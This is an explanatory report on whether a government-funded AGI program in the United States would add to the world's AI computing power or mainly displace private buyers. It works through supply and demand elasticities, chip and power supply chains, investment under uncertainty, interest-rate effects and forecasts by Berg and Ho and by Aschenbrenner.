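# Whether a State AGI Program Would Add Computing Power or Displace Private AI Computing

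## What a state program would buy, and from whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that equals or outdoes people at every kind of mental work. Since late 2024, several groups in the United States have proposed that the federal government fund its own project to build one. A state AGI program is a government-funded project to build AGI with computing power that the government buys, controls or reserves. It would need a lot of AI compute, meaning the working stock of specialized AI chips in data centers, weighted by how fast the chips calculate. Private companies are already trying to buy more of these chips than the world's factories can make, so a state program would have to compete with them for supply. The dispute is over whether the program would only make other buyers wait longer or would also lead to more chips being made.

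Suppose the Department of Energy orders a million chips for delivery next year. People who expect displacement point out that the factories that will make next year's chips are already built and running close to capacity. The government can outbid Microsoft or use the law to go ahead of it, but either way Microsoft gets fewer chips and the world ends the year with the same number. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues similarly that every chip exported to China is one that an American company or an ally does not get. The same reasoning would apply to a chip that goes to a federal laboratory.

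People who expect a state program to add computing power argue that there are few chip factories because manufacturers worry that private demand may not last. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most advanced chips, and the big memory makers have lost money by overbuilding before. CNAS found that they spent less on new plant in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had begun. If a government committed to buying ten years of output, it might get a factory or power plant built that no private buyer would have backed, and the program's chips would then add to the total supply.

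Both camps can be right, but about different years. An order for delivery next year would be filled mostly with chips that other buyers wanted, while an order for the early 2030s would give suppliers time to expand production. Most real cases would fall in between. If suppliers responded to the million-chip order by making 200,000 more chips than they otherwise would, other buyers would get 800,000 fewer. The displaced share of the order would then be 80 percent and the net new share 20 percent.

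### What has been proposed

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which its twelve members approved unanimously and sent to Congress that November, made 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that the members thought most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The report recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings with which the US government can make companies fill its orders before everyone else's.

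Those two measures affect the supply of chips differently. A long contract can give a supplier reason to build a factory. A DX rating moves its holder's orders ahead of other customers' without increasing production. It also applies only within American jurisdiction, so it can bind the chip designer Nvidia or TSMC's plant in Arizona, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The Commission therefore put a measure that can add computing power and one that can displace other buyers into the same recommendation, without discussing how they fit together.

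The Commission also did not name a price. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that there was no specific funding plan. The technology chapter of the Commission's report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States leads in total compute and cloud, so the Commission was not responding to a national shortage of chips relative to China.

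The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, offered a more detailed plan early in 2025. Its *Memos to the President* recommends several AGI "moonshots" in parallel, on the ground that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware and the country can therefore support more than one. It also recommends a large government AI cluster on a military base, where permits come quickly, under a general officer. For the longer run, it proposes a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity. The argument for several moonshots looks weak in a chip shortage, because they would compete with private companies and each other for the same chips.

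A state AGI program would enter an industry that already has more customers than it can serve. For the question of compute, this is the most important difference from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program that nearly everyone in this debate uses as a comparison. In 1942 no private company was trying to buy enriched uranium, so the government had to create the industry that produced it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray.

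As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Congress has funded a state AGI program. The closest funded effort is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up scientific research with AI. In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it for 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Its aims include new drugs and longer-lasting building materials (The Express Tribune, *US to spend $5b on health, construction research powered by AI*, 2026), and nobody involved describes it as a race to AGI. In October, the administration announced a wider set of initiatives worth more than $6 billion, but that total covers quantum computing, biomedical science and nuclear-powered space exploration as well as AI (IANS, *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*, 2026). Federal research funding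 is generally falling, and the White House science adviser expects the total to drop in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

### Buying, pooling and building

There is no program to examine, so the answer depends on which program one imagines, and people who argue about it often imagine different ones.

In the simplest design, such as the military-base cluster, the state buys chips on the open market. It pays the same suppliers the same prices as other buyers and owns what it buys. These purchases can add capacity only by raising prices. If the extra demand makes chips more expensive, and suppliers expect prices to stay high, they may build more.

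A state could instead take over or pool the computing power that private companies already have. Berg and Ho (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, define a national project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private AI resources, and that spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further and calls for nationalizing the companies without rescuing their owners. A milder option is partial government ownership, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported in June that President Trump had come to support, as Senator Bernie Sanders does. Partial ownership would give the government a proportional share of the profits, but it would not shift any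 computing power to the state unless the government also got a say over what the data centers run.

In the remaining design, the state pays for new factories, power plants and grid lines. It can do this with loans, as the infrastructure bank would, or with a purchase guarantee, which is a promise to buy a set amount of a supplier's future output, or to pay for it if no one else does, so that the supplier will build. People who argue that a state program would add computing power usually defend this design. Its weakness is lead time, the wait between ordering a factory and being able to use it, so a guarantee signed in 2027 would not increase that year's chip supply.

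An actual program would probably combine these approaches. The Commission's program includes both long contracts that could support new construction and a priority rating that takes from the existing supply.

### Which total goes up

"More compute" is also ambiguous. It can mean more AI compute in the whole world, in one country, or in the largest single project. These can change independently, so a program can multiply the largest project's compute without changing the world total.

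Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that pooling American compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They think this alone would bring very large training runs forward by about a year, without any additional chips. They do not account for how the extra demand would affect prices, so their article does not settle who would go without compute.

An invented example shows how the designs differ. Each row gives the stock in the same future year, in millions of H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the row for purchases, suppliers make no extra chips, and half of the state's chips would otherwise have gone abroad. In the row for factories, the new plants have had time to open.

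| What the state does | World | United States | Largest project | Left for others in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Buys 4 million on the open market | 30 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| Pools 12 million that American companies hold | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Pays for factories that make 4 million more | 34 | 24 | 4 | 20 |

In the top row of the last column, "others" means everyone except the largest private project, which holds 3 million. In the rows below, it means everyone except the state, so it includes that project. All private American buyers together had 20 million before the state program. They have 18 million after the open-market purchase, 8 million after pooling, and still 20 million after the factory program.

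Whether a state program "adds compute" can depend on the measure used. Someone who wants the United States to reach AGI before China may care mostly about the size of the largest project and see pooling as a success, while a startup that rents chips by the hour would see it as a disaster. Buying chips on the open market raises the American total by taking them from buyers in other countries.

### From wafer to power line

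Whether suppliers can make more depends on a chain of steps, and at several of them only a handful of companies do the work.

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, and Broadcom designs Google's, but all three rely on TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC builds circuits on thin discs of silicon to make logic wafers, then cuts the wafers into logic dies, which do the calculating. According to CNAS, TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Only Samsung and Intel try to compete at that level, and all three manufacturers buy their most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, largely because it needs clean rooms, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC has one fab operating in Arizona and plans five more there. Smartphone chips and ordinary processors are also made from logic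 wafers, so for a long time AI companies could get more wafers simply by outbidding phone makers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die. It consists of dies of ordinary working memory, or DRAM, stacked so that data reaches the logic die fast enough. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. The memory industry had more than twenty sizable producers in the 1990s, but most did not survive its booms and busts. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so until new memory fabs open, making more HBM substantially reduces the memory available for phones and laptops.

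Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one AI chip. TSMC dominates this step as well, and nearly every major AI chip needs its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. In 2023, a shortage of packaging capacity held back the whole industry. TSMC has since expanded that capacity substantially, and the worst shortages are now in wafers and memory.

The remaining steps have more suppliers. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble the chips into servers, and Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. Nvidia, Arista and Broadcom supply much of the equipment that connects servers. Epoch AI lists servers, the building and networking as the three biggest costs of a data center. The building is probably the easiest of these to speed up. Many contractors can put one up, and Elon Musk's company xAI finished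 its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be impressive.

The building then needs electricity, either from the local utility or from generators on the site. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and the first two also compete with Hitachi Energy in large transformers. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken around five years to build, though they expect government backing to shorten that.

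AI computing requires chips, memory, servers and power, so whichever is scarcest limits the total. Spending on the others only adds parts that sit unused. Power was most often the main shortage in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026, according to CNAS, it has been chips. A government that built power plants this year would therefore not get more AI compute this year. It might get some later, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, as CNAS points out, and fewer orders give chipmakers less reason to expand. The main shortage also varies by buyer. In late 2025 Microsoft was still most worried about energy, while a few months later OpenAI's executives said their problem had shifted from power to chips.

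### The size of the private buyers

The biggest customers in this chain are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers. In May 2026, CNAS estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion in capital spending that year, most of it for AI.

Federal spending on computing for researchers is tiny compared with that. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, has $30 million in funding through fiscal year 2026. CNAS calculates that the private sector is investing roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar of the resource's funding. Even the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, if spent entirely on chips in a single year, would be less than one percent of what those five companies plan to spend, and suppliers might barely notice the order. They would notice an Apollo-sized program, which Berg and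 Ho estimate would spend about $244 billion a year. That is more than a third of the five companies' combined budgets, and it would all come from one new customer.

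## What economic theory predicts when the state enters a tight market

The 80 to 20 split between displaced and new chips in the million-chip order was an assumption. Price theory lets us calculate the split from the elasticities of supply and demand. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises, over a stated period, when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Most of the chips the state buys are new if suppliers respond strongly to price and private buyers respond weakly, but if suppliers can hardly respond, most are chips that other buyers would have bought.

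### Deriving the split

If private buyers already purchase everything suppliers make, a new state order raises total demand above supply at the current price. The price then rises until extra output and private cutbacks together fill the order.

Write e for the supply elasticity and d for the private demand elasticity. A price rise of x percent increases output by e times x percent and reduces private purchases by d times x percent. If the state's order equals g percent of the market, then g = ex + dx. Solving for x gives the price rise, and dividing each part by g gives the two shares:

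- Price rise = g / (e + d)
- Net new share = e / (e + d)
- Displaced share = d / (e + d)

Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, derive the same weights for any input that a public project buys and use them to calculate the input's cost to the country. That cost is the value of the labor and materials used to produce the new supply, plus the value other buyers would have gotten from the supply the project takes from them.

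The split depends on the ratio of e to d, while the price rise depends on their sum, so prices can rise sharply even when most of the supply is new. American ethanol policy, for example, diverted about 5 percent of the world's calories from corn, wheat, rice and soybeans into fuel. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated that both elasticities were about a tenth or less, so they predicted a price rise of about 30 percent. But because farmers responded more than consumers, production would rise by about 3.5 percent and other consumption would fall by about 1.5 percent, which makes the net new share roughly 70 percent. A sharp rise in chip prices after a state purchase would therefore be weak evidence of displacement on its own.

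### An order for a tenth of the market

Suppose suppliers sell 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and the state buys 1 million. Suppose also that AI labs have fixed dollar budgets. A lab with $3 billion to spend can buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and about 1 percent fewer if the price rises by 1 percent, so the labs' demand has an elasticity of 1.

In the short run, suppliers might have a supply elasticity of 0.1, so a 10 percent price rise would increase chip output by only 1 percent. The net new share is then 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 percent. Suppliers make about 90,000 extra chips, and the labs go without the other 910,000. The formula, which is an approximation for small changes, gives a price rise of 9 percent. An exact calculation with the same elasticities gives nearly 10 percent.

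With a supply elasticity of 2, two thirds of the chips in the same state order come from added production, and the price rises by only about 3 percent.

The share of public money that becomes supplier profit also differs between the two cases. In the tight market, the price rises to about $33,000, so the state pays $33 billion. The labs still spend their whole $300 billion, so all the state's money is extra revenue for suppliers. Making the additional chips costs them about $3 billion. The remaining $30 billion, about nine tenths of the public money, is extra profit, most of it on chips they would have sold anyway. With the higher elasticity, the state pays $31 billion and only about $10 billion of it becomes extra profit.

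The higher price adds only $3 billion to the state's bill for its million chips. The labs bear most of the burden, because they spend as much as before and get 9 percent fewer chips. The ethanol mandate shifted money in a similar way. Roberts and Schlenker estimated that it cost food consumers $155 billion a year, most of which went to producers. Chip suppliers could spend their extra profit on new factories, but the profit alone would not give them reason to expect customers for the added output.

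Markups make displacement more expensive for the country as a whole. Jenkins and colleagues count monopoly markups among the distortions that separate what a good is worth to its buyer from what it costs to make. If a chip sells for $30,000 but costs $10,000 to make, producing a new one uses $10,000 of resources, while displacing one deprives a lab of at least $30,000 of value. At the original price, each chip the state gets would cost the economy an average of about $28,000 in the tight market and $17,000 in the responsive one.

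Labs may not have fixed budgets. When prices rise, a company that believes it is in a race may borrow more to avoid falling behind, which would put its demand elasticity below 1. The table gives the results for a state order equal to a tenth of the market.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Net new share | Displaced share | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 7% |
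| 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 87% | 13% | 4% |

If private buyers are reluctant to give up chips, the price has to rise further before they do. The higher price brings out more supply, which raises the net new share, but it also makes the state's purchase much more expensive. An exact calculation would give a price rise of about 29 percent in the fourth row.

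An Apollo-sized program, at $244 billion a year compared with the five big companies' $700 billion, would be too large for the approximation to hold. If the program and the companies spent all this money on the same inputs, private budgets stayed fixed, and the supply elasticity was 0.1, prices would rise by about 31 percent and total output by about 3 percent. Private buyers would get roughly a quarter less than before.

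The low and high supply elasticities could easily describe the same industry at different times. Jenkins and colleagues note that more producers usually enter over a longer period, which gives supply more weight, unless some factor of production remains constrained.

### When sellers ration

The formula assumes that sellers raise the price until everyone willing to pay it can buy. In a shortage, some sellers hold their price and make customers wait, perhaps to keep those customers after the shortage ends.

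Suppose buyers want 12 million chips at $30,000 each and suppliers make only 10 million, leaving demand for 2 million unmet. If the state buys 1 million at that price, private buyers get 9 million instead of 10 million. The displaced share is 100 percent, whatever the demand elasticity. Because the price has not changed, suppliers have no new price incentive to produce more. A DX rating has much the same effect by law, since it requires suppliers to fill the state's orders first.

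Suppliers earn no windfall in this case. The state pays $30 billion for chips that private labs would have bought at the same price, so the labs still have that money. They may spend it on rented computing or rival chips, which would raise the prices of those.

Rationing also changes which buyers go without. A price rise drives out the buyers least willing or able to pay, but when sellers ration, a startup that would have paid double may get nothing while a long-standing customer receives its full order. A long waiting list can still encourage suppliers to expand, but they have reason to distrust it, because customers who expect rationing may order more than they need.

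### When one input is missing

AI compute needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, which is another problem that the price of a finished data center doesn't reveal. *Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) models an ordinary factory in a similar way. The owner chooses the factory's capacity in advance and can then increase output by adding workers and materials, but only up to that capacity.

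If a data center uses its inputs in fixed proportions, one can calculate its supply elasticity from those of the inputs. To produce 1 percent more compute, builders need 1 percent more of every input, and each input's price has to rise enough for suppliers to provide it. That means a 5 percent increase for an input with an elasticity of 0.2, but only 0.25 percent for one with an elasticity of 4.

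Suppose that chips and memory make up 60 percent of a data center's cost and have a supply elasticity of 0.2, while power and buildings make up the other 40 percent and have a supply elasticity of 4. One percent more compute then raises that cost by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 3.1 percent. The supply elasticity of compute is therefore 1 divided by 3.1, or about 0.32.

If the state doubled the supply elasticity of power and buildings to 8, the overall elasticity of compute supply would rise only from 0.32 to 0.33. Doubling the elasticity of chips and memory to 0.4 would instead raise it to about 0.63. If the supply of chips could not grow at all, extra power would add no compute, however cheap it was.

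In practice, companies can vary the proportions of inputs somewhat, for example by keeping old chips running longer or designing new ones that need less memory. But when the state buys finished data centers, the owners of the scarce input still collect most of the extra profit, because its price has to rise most.

### Idle factories

In a slump, a state purchase can be met almost entirely with extra production, even if the same purchase would have displaced other buyers during a boom. A memory maker with idle production lines can fill a state order without taking supply from its other customers, and it has little reason to charge more.

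Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar's model explains why extra demand has such different effects on prices and output near full capacity. A company with spare capacity keeps its price at a fixed markup over cost and meets extra demand by producing more. Once it reaches its limit, it can respond only by raising its markup. An industry's supply curve is therefore almost flat when many plants have spare capacity and gets steeper as they fill up. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar found that in American industries near full capacity, an increase in demand raised prices six times as much, and output half as much, as in industries far below capacity.

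So even a busy industry can usually produce more. But an ordinary industry has many plants, and some have slack even in a boom. The most advanced chips come from a handful of fabs, so their supply curve may be steeper than the average industry's near full capacity.

A government would get more new compute per dollar by buying in a bust, but people who think the country is in a race are unlikely to want to wait for one. A long purchase commitment might bring some of the same benefit by chance. If private demand collapsed while the commitment was in force, the state's orders would keep factories running that would otherwise stand idle.

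### Building for demand years ahead

Suppliers decide whether to build new factories based on the prices they expect, and today's price matters only as far as it affects those expectations. Farmers face a smaller version of this problem because they have to plant before they know what the harvest will sell for. Roberts and Schlenker therefore model supply as depending on the price farmers expect, and they take that price from futures contracts about a year ahead.

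A chipmaker has to look much further ahead, because a fab needs years of sales to repay its cost. A surprise purchase this year may push the price up sharply without leading to any new fabs, if suppliers expect the price to fall before a fab could open. A credible order for delivery in 2032 might lead to a new fab without changing this year's price. Early notice helped in the ethanol case too. Roberts and Schlenker point out that the market could largely foresee the growth of ethanol production after a 2005 energy law, years before all the distilleries were running.

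Suppliers also have to guess how the state program will affect private demand. Barro's 1981 article on government purchases cites Bailey's earlier argument that such purchases expand the economy less when they closely replace things people would have bought for themselves. A state AGI program could have this weaker effect if customers expected it to do work they now pay private labs for. The labs would then expect lower sales and order fewer chips at any given price, so total demand might grow very little and suppliers would have little reason to build more capacity. Labs could instead treat the state as another competitor and spend more to keep up. Theory alone cannot show which reaction would be stronger.

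### Why a supplier may wait

A supplier that expects a new chip factory to make money may still wait to build it, because the investment is nearly impossible to undo. The owner cannot turn the factory into something else or sell it for what it cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard book on the subject, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to make such an investment as an option. A company that builds today gives up the chance to learn more first, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

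Suppose a fab costs $20 billion to build. It will be worth $32 billion if demand holds up and $14 billion if demand collapses, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The fab's expected value is $23 billion, so building now has an expected profit of $3 billion.

But suppose the supplier could find out next year which of these will happen. If it waits, it will build only if demand has held up, and it will then make $12 billion. There is an even chance of that, so waiting has an expected profit of $6 billion next year, worth about $5.5 billion today at 10 percent interest. Waiting is therefore better than building now, even though building now would be profitable on average.

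Extra demand during a boom does little to persuade a supplier to build now, because a supplier that waits can still profit from the boom. Building now would become the better choice if either the good outcome rose from $32 billion to $86 billion or the bad outcome rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion. A state that wants more factories therefore does better to promise purchases in a downturn than to pay high prices during a boom.

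McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait to start an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its cost. This helps explain how a company such as TSMC can turn orders away and still look cautious about expanding.

Government can also create the uncertainty. Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) models a company that knows a tax change is coming but does not know the new rate. The company stops investing for a while, then carries out its postponed projects in a burst once it learns the rate. If suppliers viewed a state AGI program the same way, a long debate in Congress over its size and rules could slow private construction before the government had bought anything. A quick decision, even one against the program, might then release some of the delayed investment.

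This argument is weaker when a competitor could take the project, because waiting might mean losing it. Stokey's company does not face that risk because the opportunity is its own. TSMC has few rivals for the most advanced chips, so it can wait more safely than a memory maker, which has two large competitors.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty reduces investment when projects are quick to complete, but can increase it over some range when they take long enough. A company that waits for proof of a boom before starting a three-year project may open its factory after the best years have passed. Fabs and power plants take years to build, so more uncertainty may not always mean fewer of them.

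### Temporary and lasting programs

A temporary program should lead suppliers to build less new capacity than a lasting one of the same yearly size. Suppose the state promises to buy chips for five years, and a supplier needs three years to build a fab that will run for ten. The program will buy from the new fab for two years at most. For the other eight, the supplier depends on the same private demand it was already worried about. When the program ends, the state might also sell or rent out its computing power, which would depress the market just as the supplier was trying to find new customers.

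If the state promised to buy for fifteen years, its orders could cover the fab's whole working life. They would also leave the supplier better off if private demand fell, and that possibility matters most when it is deciding whether to build now or wait. Both effects depend on the supplier believing the promise. A program that Congress has to fund again each year may look temporary to a chipmaker, whatever its official length.

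Models of the whole economy mostly find that permanent changes in government purchases have larger effects than temporary ones. Baxter and King (1993) found this in *Fiscal Policy in General Equilibrium*, and *The Macroeconomic Effects of Government Spending*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond published in 1990, found it for investment and output. However, Barro cites an argument by Hall that temporary purchases can have a substantial effect because people shift their work into the period when the government is buying.

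These models only loosely support the claim about fabs, because much of their effect comes from households working more when they expect higher taxes for a long time. The chip industry's construction times and fear of overbuilding are a more direct reason to expect a lasting program to add more capacity.

### Competing for savings

If the state borrows to pay for physical inputs, it competes with companies for savings as well as for the inputs themselves. "Crowding out" usually refers to this competition for savings. The Treasury sells more bonds, interest rates rise, and some companies' projects are no longer worth borrowing for. That can happen even if the government spends the money on something no AI company wants.

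Plante, Richter and Zubairy, in *Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, describe two ways in which government debt can raise interest rates. It can displace productive private capital, which raises the return on the remaining capital. Investors may also demand higher yields because they fear inflation or default.

The effect on AI companies would probably be small. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The national debt can crowd out investments in the economy*, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that each extra percentage point of federal debt relative to national income raises ten-year interest rates by 0.02 percentage points. Gimbel (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee in March that 49 points of extra projected debt had raised long-term Treasury yields by about 0.97 points, which is nearly the same ratio.

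An Apollo-sized program funded entirely by borrowing would add about $1.2 trillion of debt over five years, or roughly 4 percent of US national income. By that ratio, interest rates would rise by about 0.08 percentage points. The Dallas Fed (2026) reports Wall Street estimates of around $300 billion in AI-related investment-grade bonds this year. The higher rate would add about $240 million a year in interest on those bonds, which is trivial compared with the companies' spending on data centers.

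This would affect other borrowers too. The Peterson Foundation also reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each extra dollar of deficit reduces private investment by 33 cents. For a program of $244 billion a year, that would be about $80 billion, spread over housing, factories and everything else people borrow to build. Companies with thin returns would probably cut back before AI labs did. The 33 cents therefore differs from the displaced share, which includes only the AI compute that other buyers lose.

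A short program might raise interest rates more than a lasting one. In the standard theory that Mankiw describes, temporary government purchases raise real interest rates, while permanent ones leave them unchanged. But in Mankiw's own model, rates fall when purchases rise, and he offers this as a possible explanation of how rates behaved around wars. The estimates for federal debt are a better guide because they measure the effect of borrowing directly.

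In 2026, AI companies' borrowing has also put pressure on government borrowing. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) cites a Yardeni Research analysis, which found that heavy corporate borrowing had pushed up Treasury yields while the gap between corporate and Treasury rates barely changed. The Dallas Fed estimated that this year's AI bonds could add up to an eighth as much long-term debt to the market as Treasury issuance, after adjusting for maturity. MSCI, in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, is more doubtful about the size of the effect but accepts that large amounts of new debt will draw some money away from other bonds.

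How much a state program would add to this borrowing depends partly on whether chip sellers respond by raising prices or by rationing. If prices rose, labs with fixed dollar budgets would borrow as much as before and get fewer chips, so the state's borrowing would add to theirs. If sellers rationed chips instead, labs that couldn't get them would have unspent money and might borrow less. In that case, rationing would reduce private labs' computing power the most while putting the least extra pressure on interest rates.

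## Forecasts of how much compute a state program could buy

How much compute a state program would take from other buyers depends partly on the size of its budget relative to the market. The most detailed estimate is from Berg and Ho, published in July 2025. They calculated how much AI compute the United States could buy with the same shares of national income it spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

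Berg and Ho concluded that a project on this scale could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run as of late 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the national project's run would be about 400 times as large.

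### Two calculations with opposite assumptions

Berg and Ho reached their figure in two ways. One starts with a budget in which the state spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. An H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they expect later chips to improve on that by 30 percent a year. They assume the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, then double the result because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

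In the other calculation, Berg and Ho extend the trend in Nvidia's AI revenue and assume that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI compute. American spending would then average about $230 billion a year and buy 27 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them for 100 days would give roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

The two results are close, but their agreement is only weak support for either, because the calculations make opposite assumptions about supply. Dividing a budget by an expected price assumes that the state can spend $732 billion over three years without raising the price. In the previous section's terms, supply is perfectly elastic and the displaced share is zero. The Nvidia calculation instead assumes that the project gets chips American companies would have bought anyway, so it adds none to the total.

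The results match only because an Apollo-sized budget happened to be about as large as the private spending that Berg and Ho projected. If the state and the companies both spent their money, they would together bid about $474 billion a year for a supply worth $230 billion according to the trend. Berg and Ho leave out the effect on prices, which would determine how many chips each side got.

Their analysis of electricity has a similar gap. They estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the country could supply this because developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, but they note that much of that capacity was meant for data centers anyway. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby power plants, which would take it from existing customers.

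The 7.4-gigawatt figure also looks too low. It works out to about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, while Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects data centers to need 550 watts for each one added in 2027. At that rate the project would need about 15 gigawatts, more than the planned gas plants could supply. Berg and Ho seem to have scaled both power and speed down to 40 percent, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power.

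### What pooling contributes

Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could bring compute scaling forward by two years. About one of those years would come from pooling compute. The compute used in the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so multiplying the largest project's compute by four or five equals roughly a year of growth.

The rest of the gain comes from building power faster and putting a larger part of the pooled compute into a single run, not from making more chips. If all 27 million H100-equivalents ran one calculation for 100 days, none of them could serve customers during that time.

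A government gains less from pooling private compute when one company already uses a large share of it. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation. Combining the hyperscalers' holdings would therefore have given one project roughly five to seven times OpenAI's compute. Dean expects the leading company to use about 20 percent by the end of 2027. If he is right and the hyperscalers' share stays the same, pooling would give a project only about three and a half times the leading company's compute.

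Dean expects China's share of the world's AI compute to stay around 13 percent, but he expects pooling to direct nearly all of it toward AGI. The compute that China uses for AGI would then rise from 2 percent of the world total to 12 percent.

### An Apollo budget in the 2026 market

Private spending has grown so much since mid-2025 that the same state budget would now be much smaller by comparison. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 percent of US national income. Berg and Ho projected that $244 billion a year would slightly exceed all American spending on AI hardware. That amount is now about a quarter of private spending on AI chips and data centers worldwide, and it would be a fifth of the combined total if the state spent it too.

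Relative to the American economy, private AI spending is therefore nearly four times as large as Apollo was at its peak. A national project that took over the companies' data centers and replaced their investment with an Apollo-sized budget would slow construction. To speed it up, the government would have to add its money to the companies' spending and keep them willing to invest.

The table applies the previous section's method to a $1 trillion market, assuming that private buyers keep their dollar budgets fixed and that everyone buys the same mix of inputs. The last row is for a program closer to what some forecasters have imagined.

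| State spending per year | State share of combined spending | Private buyers get less by, if supply elasticity is 0.1 | Private buyers get less by, if supply elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project) | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| $244 billion (Apollo) | 20% | 18% | 7% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 47% | 21% |

About 90 percent of the Apollo-sized purchase would displace private AI computing in the tight market, compared with about 31 percent under the higher elasticity.

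An 18 percent loss would be serious for private buyers, but they could still end the year with far more compute than they began with. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, an 18 percent loss is like receiving each delivery two to three months late. Private purchases would therefore still rise, and measuring displacement from the sales figures would require estimating how much faster they would have risen without the state program.

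The state's share also shrinks quickly if private spending keeps growing. Epoch AI found that hyperscalers were raising capital spending by around 70 percent a year. A $1 trillion market growing at that rate adds $244 billion in about five months. But the companies may not be able to sustain that growth. In June, Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* that capital spending by the five largest spenders was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If they ran short of money and cut their orders, a state program could buy output that suppliers had expected to sell to them, and would displace much less private computing.

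### Aschenbrenner's trillions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger program a year before Berg and Ho. In *The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts and that "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power." He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As a precedent, he cited Congress's response to COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, when it appropriated more than a tenth of national income within weeks.

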